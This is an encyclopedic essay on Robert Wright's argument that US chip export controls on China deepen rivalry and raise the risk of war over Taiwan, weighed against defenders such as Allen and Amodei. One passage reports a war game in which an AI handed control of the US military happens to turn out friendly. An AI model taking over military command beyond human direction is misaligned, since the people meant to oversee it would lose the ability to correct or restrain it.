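# Robert Wright's criticism of US chip export controls on China

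## Robert Wright, the October 2022 chip controls and the case for them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines that make such chips. Robert Wright, an American journalist who writes the NonZero Newsletter, thinks these chip export controls are bad policy. He argues that they deepen the rivalry between the two countries, speed up China's own chip industry, raise the risk of war over Taiwan and make a US–China agreement on AI less likely. He usually calls the policy the "chip war".

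Wright studied sociobiology, the forerunner of evolutionary psychology, at Princeton, and became known for his books on evolution and religion, including *The Moral Animal* (1994) and *The Evolution of God* (2009). He has written for the New Republic, Time, Slate and the Atlantic, co-founded the video discussion site Bloggingheads.tv in 2005, and hosts a podcast, *Robert Wright's Nonzero*. In 2026 he published a book about AI, *The God Test*. He approached the chip controls as a generalist who had long held two ideas about how nations get into trouble.

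The introduction to Robert Wright's 1999 book *Nonzero*, *The Storm Before the Calm*, borrows a distinction from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis or chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, depending on whether they cooperate. The book argues that non-zero-sum games have multiplied over the history of life and human societies. *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*, NonZero Newsletter's statement of purpose, lists AI arms races alongside climate change and pandemics as examples of such games. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people also enjoy having more than their neighbours, so cooperation will level off at some point. His objection has some force for chips, because a military advantage is worth having only if the other side lacks it.

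Wright's other idea is cognitive empathy, which Wright (2022), in *The Radical Power of Cognitive Empathy*, defines as understanding how another party sees the world, without necessarily sharing its feelings or wishing it well. This understanding makes it easier to predict what an adversary will do. His historical example is the approach to the First World War, when governments took each other's defensive preparations for offensive ones and answered in kind, a spiral that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. The essay came out on 3 October 2022, four days before the chip rule. Wright (2023), in *The ultimate Blob blind spot*, proposed that most American foreign policy failures stem from a shortage of cognitive empathy. In the interview *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, he complained that anyone who tries to see things as the governments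 of Russia or China do gets called an apologist.

### Compute and the firms that supply it

Training and running AI systems takes processing power, usually called compute. Training a large model means doing simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and developers spread the work over thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, suit the job because they do many calculations at once. Their usefulness for this work depends on how fast they calculate and exchange data with the chips around them.

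Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates their design. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia dominates partly because programmers write for its CUDA software platform, and a customer who leaves it would have to re-solve many problems that CUDA already handles. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips in factories that cost billions of dollars. To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Analysts call such firms choke points because a government that can stop one of them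 from serving a customer can keep that customer out of advanced computing.

### What the rule of 7 October 2022 did

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) fills about thirty pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but its structure is fairly simple.

A chip needs a licence for China if it meets two tests. It must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be at least 4,800. Allen explains that the data exchange test was meant to single out chips for data centres and spare those in video game consoles. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", which makes the licence requirement a ban in practice.

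Those tests would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's production line includes American machines, so US law covers the finished chip. If the chip exceeds the thresholds and TSMC knows that it is bound for China, TSMC needs the US government's permission to ship it. Every fab in the world uses some US equipment, so every chip of this class falls under the rule.

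The rule is also meant to limit China's ability to make such chips at home. US firms need a licence to sell China certain advanced chipmaking machines, and to sell even ordinary supplies to a Chinese factory that makes chips beyond set limits. For processors the limit is roughly the 16 or 14 nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips); for working memory it is 18 nanometres, and for storage memory 128 layers. Selling parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines also requires a licence. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, only reached mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel.

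Finally, "US persons" need a licence to help a Chinese fab make chips beyond those limits, even if every item involved is foreign. The term covers US companies, citizens, permanent residents and anyone living in the US. This rule hurt Chinese fabs immediately, because many of their machines need servicing every couple of days. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* (2022) reported that at least 43 senior executives in Chinese chip firms were US citizens, who might now have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

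### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 revision

Nvidia, for example, rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and 312 times 16 is 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The chip's links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. The A100 met both tests, so exporting it required a licence.

A month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market. It calculated about as fast as the A100 and still scored 4,992, but Nvidia had cut its data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, and the A800 met just one. It was not yet known whether chips with slower links could still train leading models.

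The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November of that year, removed the test for data exchange. A chip that scores 4,800 or more on "total processing performance", in substance the old product of speed and bit length, now needs a licence however slow its links are. This change brought the A800 under the controls. The revision also added "performance density", which is processing performance divided by chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same power from smaller chips. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, notes an exemption for chips that score below 4,800 and that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, which kept some protection for gaming chips. The US government changed the rules again in 2025 and 2026.

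### The case for the controls

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the reasoning three weeks before the rule in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced chips. He said that computing speeds up progress in many other fields, and he pointed to the sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's military over time.

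The Bureau of Industry and Security gave more specific grounds in the rule itself. It said that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said that the Chinese state was using AI to watch its own citizens.

Supporters give two reasons for banning sales to everyone in China and not just to the army. The first is "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology at the military's disposal. The second is that an earlier, narrower ban failed. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to Allen, the National University of Defense Technology bought the banned Xeons through shell companies and went on building leading supercomputers with them.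 This is probably the supporters' strongest evidence. It counts heavily against the idea that a narrow ban would work, though it does not settle how much military harm a general ban prevents.

The link between chips and weapons is still indirect. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, explained in an interview with Schneider and Zhang (2022), *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, that modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines and people to service them. Wolf thought the approach was justified and saw no sign in the rule of a purely economic motive, but he said the overwhelming majority of uses for the controlled items are commercial. A reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the policy was described by the rule's military language or by Sullivan's talk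 of the largest possible lead. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, later defended the controls openly as a way to keep democracies ahead.

Allen's main contribution was to answer the charge that the controls would be self-defeating. When news of a ban on Nvidia's best chips broke in September 2022, critics said it would hand Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. Allen agreed that a ban on chips alone would do that. The October rule made sense to him because it also cut off what Chinese companies needed to build replacements. Chinese designers would gain customers but lose access to US design software and foreign fabs. Chinese fabs would lose US machines, and Chinese toolmakers would lose US components. He described the aim as "strangling with an intent to kill". Because officials meant to hold the thresholds fixed while the rest of the world advanced,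 the gap between China and other countries would widen by itself.

Some critics objected to the timing of the controls. The compute used in the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months, so they thought the United States should wait until China depended on its chips even more. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, replied that nobody could forecast that future leverage well, particularly when China was hiding its progress. They added that the leverage would shrink if researchers found ways to train models with less compute. They also doubted that spending would make China independent, since it had fallen well short of the chip targets it set in 2015. However, the possibility of training models with less compute is also a reason to expect less from the controls, even if they are imposed early.

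### Doubts from the start

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had warned against such a ban before it came. Sheehan (2022) explains why in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*. Chip designers, fabs and toolmakers improve by working with each other and trading feedback. As long as China's best designers could use TSMC, and its fabs could buy foreign machines, they had little reason to work with weaker Chinese partners. Selling to China therefore made it more capable in the short term but kept it dependent in the long term. The ban would force Chinese firms to work with each other. The Biden administration was betting that losing components and foreign expertise would hurt them more than this collaboration would help.

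Sheehan expected devastating effects for one to three years, and growing access to alternative supplies within four to ten years. Beyond that, the outcome looked deeply uncertain. Much of the new supply might come from foreign companies that removed American parts from their products to escape US law. Satellites offered a precedent. After Washington restricted their export, the US share of the world market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later.

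Others estimated how long China would need to recover. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, had predicted in 2021 that export controls would push China to make everything itself within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, expected a delay of two to five years, not ten. CSIS countered such forecasts with an estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion, and noted that Taiwan and South Korea had built their industries on foreign tools and know-how. But it also reported SMIC's claim to be making 7-nanometre chips already, without the ASML machines that most experts thought necessary.

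Toolmakers in allied countries were the more immediate problem. The controls on machines did not include a foreign direct product rule, and Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could build substitutes for some American tools within months. By December 2022, both governments had reportedly agreed to adopt their own controls.

Most of these doubts concern whether the controls would work, but Sheehan also criticized their "strongly zero-sum approach" to China, which appealed less to smaller allies with no ambition to be the dominant superpower. China's leaders objected in similar terms. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, records that Xi Jinping told Biden in Bali in November 2022 that technology wars and severed supply chains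 "serve no one's interests". A month later, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

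## 2022 to 2024: Wright's argument that the controls feed rivalry

The chip controls do not appear in any of the 2022 headlines in NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap*. In *Earthling*, in the newsletter's year-end issue of 27 December, Wright (2022) listed them among five signs of a second Cold War. He reported, without further comment, that some observers called them a declaration of economic war. In a separate item, he warned that making AI systems behave as people intend could be especially hard if the United States and China were racing to build them.

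In *Earthling* on 24 March 2023, Wright called the controls "draconian" and said they had deepened the Cold War with China, making a worldwide discussion of AI's risks even less likely. He admitted that slowing AI down would be very hard even without a Cold War.

In April, Wright (2023) made clearer why he cared so much about that discussion. In *The world's very big AI test*, he gave an example of how harm from AI can cross borders: hacking bots released in one country that spread to computers everywhere. But a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind the others, so each has a reason to wait. Everyone could gain if everyone accepted restraint, which makes this a non-zero-sum game, and the way to win it is a binding agreement that governments can monitor. In June, Wright (2023) urged the United States to draw China into an international effort to guide AI, in *The AI revolution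 calls for a foreign policy revolution*, which also ran in the Washington Post.

### The spiral, step by step

Wright's account of the controls follows the pattern of a security dilemma, the spiral he had described in the approach to the First World War. Neither side can be sure what the other intends, so both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. The March issue reported the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss's argument that this was happening over Taiwan, where American pledges and weapons meant as deterrence could look to Chinese leaders like provocation.

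Wright's argument, applied to chips, is that US officials describe their export restrictions as defensive, while many people in China see an effort to keep their country down. The Chinese government then responds, and people in Washington take the response as proof of hostility and a reason to restrict more.

US officials described their intentions as defensive. Five months before the rule, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the United States did not seek to block China from its role as a major power or to stop its economy from growing. The Council on Foreign Relations recalled this assurance a week after the rule came out and judged that the policy looked increasingly like something from the Cold War. Yglesias (2022), in *One Billion Americans*, pointed out that the controls did not punish any specific Chinese misdeed. China therefore had nothing in particular it could stop doing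 in exchange for relief, which made it harder for the policy to look defensive.

Chinese officials publicly accused the United States of trying to hold China back. The day after the rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony" (Tricontinental, 2023). Xi Jinping blamed Washington for a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain China, according to Farrell and Newman's *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (2023). Officials might have said such things whatever they believed, but Americans gave them plenty of statements to cite. *The Chip War with China Is Just Getting Started*, a Forbes commentary in favour of the controls, praised them as a strategy "to stop a high-tech rival in its tracks".

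This is a problem for one version of Wright's argument. In a security dilemma, each side usually thinks the other is more aggressive than it is. If the United States really was trying to hold back China's AI industry, then the Chinese reading was roughly correct, and better explanations from Washington would not have changed it. Wright's argument can still hold, because cognitive empathy would have helped US officials foresee the harm the controls would do. Wright (2023), in *Blinken's China damage control*, wrote that China naturally took the restrictions, "whatever [their] merits", as economic war, and noted that some people compared them to the oil embargo that led Japan to attack Pearl Harbor. But if the Chinese reading was correct, the remedy has to be a different policy, since China would not believe reassurance alone.

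China retaliated, though slowly. After complaining to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, it began to pressure some Western companies with fines, investigations and arrests of local staff, according to a Financial Times report that Wright relayed in April 2023. In May, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, saying its products had failed a security review. From August, Chinese exporters needed a licence to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls again, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. Doomberg, in *Is the Chip War Already Lost?*, quoted an analysis that described restrictions on critical minerals as, for the first time, a direct response to restrictions on advanced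 technology.

These measures fit the argument fairly well. The Chinese government cited security, as the US government had, and tightened its limits on metals as the US tightened its controls. But China did nothing close to Pearl Harbor in these two years. The Micron decision came more than seven months after the rule, and requiring licences for two metals is a much smaller measure than cutting a country off from advanced computing.

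The evidence is thinnest for the last step, in which a Chinese response leads to American escalation. The best example concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone company. In 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip. Fake advertisements for it with Raimondo's picture spread on social media. Wright (2024) suggested in *Has Biden's Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?* that the timing might have been deliberate. He quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology, as saying that new US restrictions were on the way. Triolo, who called them "the Huawei revenge rule", thought they were coming partly because Huawei's successes had led Congress to press for them and partly because Raimondo was angry.

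Triolo was guessing at Raimondo's motives. Raimondo had told Foreign Policy that there were doubts about whether Huawei could make such chips in quantity, and that China still lagged in AI. But if Triolo was right, a Chinese company had provoked the United States by succeeding at something the controls were supposed to prevent, and China could avoid provoking it only by failing. That is harder to escape than an ordinary security dilemma, where a state can at least try to signal that its weapons are defensive.

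The same issue set out the other costs that Wright saw in the policy: friction with allies whose companies lost sales, a weaker reason for China to avoid war over Taiwan, and a harder path to any dialogue on AI. On 2 October 2024 he recorded a full conversation with Triolo, which he published under the title *Is the Chip War against China Backfiring?*

American politics may also push toward escalation even when China does nothing to provoke it. In June 2023 Wright reported that members of Congress were introducing more than 20 bills a week that mentioned China. Representative Lauren Underwood said that many of these were introduced so that their sponsors could later call anyone who opposed them "soft on China". If she was right, some of the hostility in Washington would have continued however mildly the Chinese government behaved. That weakens the idea of a spiral, but it hardly supports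 the controls.

### Could the two countries cooperate on AI anyway?

All of this matters for AI only if a bad relationship prevents cooperation on it. In the summer of 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in Foreign Affairs that China and the United States look for common ground on AI. Wright took them to mean that the two countries could do this while staying adversaries on everything else. He replied in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* that if AI's dangers were as grave as Bremmer and Suleyman said, both governments should give a "big demotion" to the disputes between them.

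The case against the controls depends on this disagreement, because if governments can keep AI separate from their other disputes, they can restrict chips and still agree on safety. Events in 2024 gave some support to Bremmer and Suleyman. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI, and in November Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, while the controls remained in force. But that agreement required neither side to give up anything it was known to want, or to let anyone inspect its data centres. A limit on the development of powerful AI would require much more trust.

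### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 15,000 words. Most of it describes the good that AI could do, such as fitting a century of medical progress into five or ten years. In a short section on geopolitics, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would offer to share the benefits and gradually win over more of the world. Its adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the same bargain as everyone else. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) quotes Amodei on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" for the democracies.

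This plan is attractive partly because it depends little on trust. Outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is being used for, so either side could sign an agreement and secretly carry on. A coalition with a large enough lead would have less to fear from such cheating. Unlike a policy of pure denial, the plan also offers China something at the end.

Wright answered it at length in a conversation with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. They recorded the conversation on 26 November 2024, and Labenz released it as *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* Wright had recently written about Anthropic's and Meta's decisions to work with the US military, and he thought nobody who had read Amodei's essay closely should have been surprised.

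Wright first complained that the deal's terms were missing, including what China would have to do to "give up competing". He assumed it could still compete economically. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese regime was even supposed to survive the deal, and called it an offer that China could not refuse. Wright suspected that Chinese leaders were only starting to take the strategy seriously, and that they would see it as a stranglehold followed by a demand for submission.

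Wright also attacked an assumption he saw behind the plan, that China wants to impose its form of government on other countries. He said there was no good evidence for this. In his view, China will do business with anybody, and Americans are projecting their own habit of trying to remake other countries. He conceded that China presses Hollywood studios over how their films show its territorial claims, but thought there were other explanations for that. Even if he is right about China's aims, Amodei would still have reason enough to want a lead, because a government with no wish to export its system could use far better AI to coerce its neighbours.

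His objection about what happens after the United States wins the lead seems stronger. The United States would spend years making China hate it, then have to persuade China that it was generous and trustworthy, even though its president could change every four years. Meanwhile, the race would reduce what each country knew about the other and push companies to release models without enough testing.

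Amodei's plan also raises the question of what China would do while the coalition pulled ahead. Labenz had just come from a conference in Berkeley where a former national security official presented a similar strategy. When Labenz asked how China would respond, the official said, more or less, that he had no good answer. At the same event, Labenz played in a four-hour war game set in 2027. The Chinese government, short of chips and a step behind in AI, saw that it was about to run out of options, and a war over Taiwan broke out. The players put the American chance of winning at roughly even. The US president then handed the military to an AI, which won the war and turned out to be friendly, as a secret dice roll at the start had determined. The game can't show what China would really do, but it does point to a gap in Amodei's plan, which works only if the weaker side waits until it is too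 weak to fight.

Wright's alternative was to repair the US relationship with China before negotiating about AI. The United States would stop lecturing China about human rights and stop imposing sanctions over them, because he thought the sanctions mostly hurt the people they were meant to help. A US president would promise to send no more weapons to Taiwan and to discourage provocative visits. In return, Xi would promise not to invade or stage confrontational military displays during that president's term. Once they had set the Taiwan dispute aside, the two countries could start exchanging data and letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Wright thought the offer was worth making even if China refused.

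Wright himself called the idea vague, and it has a weakness he had noticed in Amodei's idea. If American policy changes too often to sustain a long campaign of pressure, it may also change too often to sustain a long agreement. Labenz, who shared most of Wright's worries, said he had no satisfactory plan either.

### The rivalry before the controls

Defenders of the controls reply that Wright has the order of events wrong. In *A Newer World Order*, Henshall (2023) wrote that Washington had hoped for decades that trade would show China the merits of democracy, but China "preferred to launch a new rivalry" built on surveillance and central control. China also wanted its own chips long before Biden's October 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and published ambitious targets for self-sufficiency in 2015.

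Wright does not claim that the controls started the rivalry. In June 2023 he wrote that it was hard to say which country had done more to damage the relationship, but that over the previous two years, at least, Washington "seems to have taken the lead". American policy also contributed to the earlier rivalry. The Wire China's *Everything We're Competing On* (2022) described the October rule as the culmination of a US technology policy "seven years in the making". The Trump administration had already kept Huawei out of American 5G networks and forced it off the Android phone platform. Huawei responded by writing its own operating system. The earlier history shows that China had its own reasons for seeking technological independence and that American restrictions added to them.

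The defenders' reply is a stronger objection to the idea that lifting the controls would change much. If the two countries were already at odds over Taiwan, and China was going to pursue its own chips regardless, ending the controls would remove one grievance among several. Wright's proposal to Labenz fits this view better than his rhetoric about the chip war does, because the first steps he listed dealt with human rights, Taiwan and the South China Sea, and did not include lifting the chip controls.

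## 2025: DeepSeek, Taiwan and the argument that the controls backfire

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later, the company's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Investors had assumed that a leading model needed huge numbers of Nvidia's best chips, but DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $6 million.

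On 28 January, in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China*, Wright (2025) criticized US technology policy on two grounds. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 highlighted "a fundamental flaw" in the chip war, and that restricting China's chip imports could lead to war over Taiwan. These claims need separate evidence, because the controls could fail to hold China back without making war more likely, or make war more likely by succeeding.

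### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

Two months earlier, Wright had told Nathan Labenz that the chip war was speeding up China's chipmaking. The day after Wright's post, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers who were short of chips were learning to do more with each one through software, so the controls might be accelerating China's progress in AI.

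Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year for everyone. V3 came about a year after the US models it resembled, and he judged it weaker than they were, by an amount equivalent to roughly a twofold difference in training cost. By these estimates, a Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as its American predecessors would have been normal progress. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training its comparable model.

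He also doubted that DeepSeek was short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and he guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. Some were probably smuggled, some were H800s bought before the 2023 revision banned them, and some were H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, and the chip count was reported, not confirmed. But if he was right, the controls had barely limited DeepSeek, so R1 is poor evidence either that scarcity made the company efficient or that the controls worked. Amodei thought the real test of the controls would come in 2026 and 2027, when he expected the most powerful models to need millions of chips. He argued that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases but not $100 billion. He also didn't think that efficiency makes chips less valuable,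 because developers put whatever they save into training better models.

DeepSeek's own statements support him on the value of chips. Its chief executive said in 2024 that access to chips was the company's biggest obstacle. When it released a new model in late 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that it lagged behind US models and gave limited computing as the key reason, according to The New York Times' *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*. The head of Huawei's cloud business also said in 2024 that nobody would deny that China faced "limited computing power". DeepSeek may have wanted to blame a shortage for falling behind, but Huawei had good reason to play the shortage down because it sells the Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

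### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI measures total computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's current chips are much faster than Huawei's, so that works out to 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

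The most immediate constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips that year depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and half use a slower kind. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

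The other constraint is manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, lacks the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Gregory Allen predicted roughly this in 2022. The October 2022 rule is only partly responsible, because the Dutch government had been withholding permission to export ASML's best machines to China since 2019.

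Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 would fill more than 280 sites of that size.

The best evidence for Wright's side is the shift in Chinese demand. Analysts at Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors to drop from 66 percent in 2024 to roughly 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. They blamed both the US restrictions and Chinese pressure to buy from domestic suppliers. Demand can also help a chipmaker improve its software. Nvidia's became good partly because leading AI companies kept running into faults and Nvidia kept fixing them. Epoch AI notes that the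 controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which could start the same process there, much as Matt Sheehan had warned in 2022.

Epoch AI thinks this process is still at an early stage. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei designed its chips with slower memory for processing users' prompts, a different job in which memory speed matters less. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. That may be changing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is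 plausible.

### Close models, distant compute

China's models may seem surprisingly good given how little compute it has. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months in 2026, down from 12–14 months, and treats the narrowing as evidence against the idea that denying compute preserves a lead. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

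These figures don't measure compute. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter largely because they are cheap and openly available. A follower can also stay close with fewer chips because it knows which ideas worked. Labenz pointed out to Wright that DeepSeek had produced a reasoning model about nine weeks after OpenAI showed its first, o1. Labenz thought theft was possible but that DeepSeek's researchers were probably just good, and that they knew where to look because they had seen what OpenAI achieved. A country can keep up like this and still lack the chips to serve huge numbers of users or to run as many experiments as its rival. American companies may also get less from their extra compute than Amodei expected, in which case the controls are limiting something that matters less than he thought.

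Nobody can observe a China without the controls, but some of the difference can be estimated. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese developers would therefore almost certainly have more compute today if they had been free to buy it. It is much harder to estimate how far behind Huawei would be without the controls. China was already funding a domestic chip industry in 2014 and would have continued, though its AI companies would have had less reason to struggle with Huawei's software.

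So far the evidence supports a narrower claim than Wright's. The controls have helped Huawei win customers, but they have also left China with far less compute than it would otherwise have had. That could change, because Sheehan expected China to find growing alternative supplies four to ten years after the rule, and only four have passed.

### Taiwan's factories and the cost of war

Wright made his fullest argument about Taiwan in his conversation with Labenz, published by The Cognitive Revolution. Until a few years earlier, he said, both China and the West had got their best AI chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A war would shut those factories down whoever won, because the United States would probably bomb them if it lost and they rely on ongoing support from ASML. Wright compared this to mutually assured destruction. After the controls cut China off, he said, "whatever disincentive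 existed for China to invade" had "definitely been lessened".

Wright imagined Chinese leaders redoing the calculation each year, as more American weapons reached Taiwan, and caring less each time about what happened to TSMC. He was not predicting that they would blow up the factories out of spite. China was also building up its own industry, so it might soon be better placed than the West to keep making fairly advanced chips after a war.

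These arguments concern what China would lose in a war, but Wright added that it might also gain a motive for one. If its leaders came to share the Silicon Valley belief that extremely powerful AI was only a few years away, they would want to cut off the United States' supply of chips from Taiwan as soon as possible.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, made a similar argument about motive and added a time frame. TSMC had opened an advanced factory in Arizona, but chips made there still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and the United States was unlikely to become independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. If Chinese leaders feared falling permanently behind, they would have more reason to attack before that date, when an attack would do more to slow American AI. Wright had complained that the foreign policy establishment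 never discussed such dangers, but this article, published in August 2025, was written by two researchers from Washington institutions.

The argument about motive is in tension with the claim that the controls backfire, because China has the most reason to attack TSMC if the controls are working and it is losing the race. If Huawei were catching up, China could wait. Epoch AI's figures make this danger look more serious, because nearly all of Nvidia's lead in output comes from factories in Taiwan. The United States would lose far more AI computing power than China if a war destroyed those factories.

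Still, Beijing's claim to Taiwan goes back to 1949, long before anyone made AI chips there. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decision. A Hoover Institution chapter on what Taiwan's fall would mean suggests that China's rulers may think taking the island is worth the economic damage. If so, access to TSMC never restrained them much, so losing it changes little. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) also argues that the island's chip industry is a weak incentive to invade.

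The controls also left much of the old deterrent in place. They cover only advanced chips, and Taiwan makes many of the ordinary ones used in cars and other goods. Wright told Labenz that an invasion would bring heavy sanctions on an economy already in trouble. His podcast feed has also carried an episode called *Why China Won't Invade Taiwan*, with the tagline "Taiwan is MUCH safer than you think". That is compatible with his argument, since a small risk can still grow.

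Some supporters of the controls think they make war less likely. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) gives deterrence as the main reason for keeping a lead in AI while China is threatening Taiwan and Japan. This may be right as long as Chinese leaders think that time is on their side. Labenz passed on a question from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked why TSMC would still be there if the Chinese government believed American forecasts about AI. Mowshowitz answered that it did not yet believe them. Wright said that "you can't argue with the game theory here", and he is probably right about the direction of the effect. Its size depends on what a few people in Beijing believe, and neither he nor his critics have good evidence about that.

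### Chips and rare earths in 2025

US policy changed direction several times that year. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July it reversed the decision after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he argued that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to do without them. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary.

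In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of cars, weapons and electronics. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which made this a more powerful form of retaliation than its earlier limits on gallium and germanium. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's admission in June that China had "cornered the market", and argues that the United States must adjust to a world in which other countries control choke points too.

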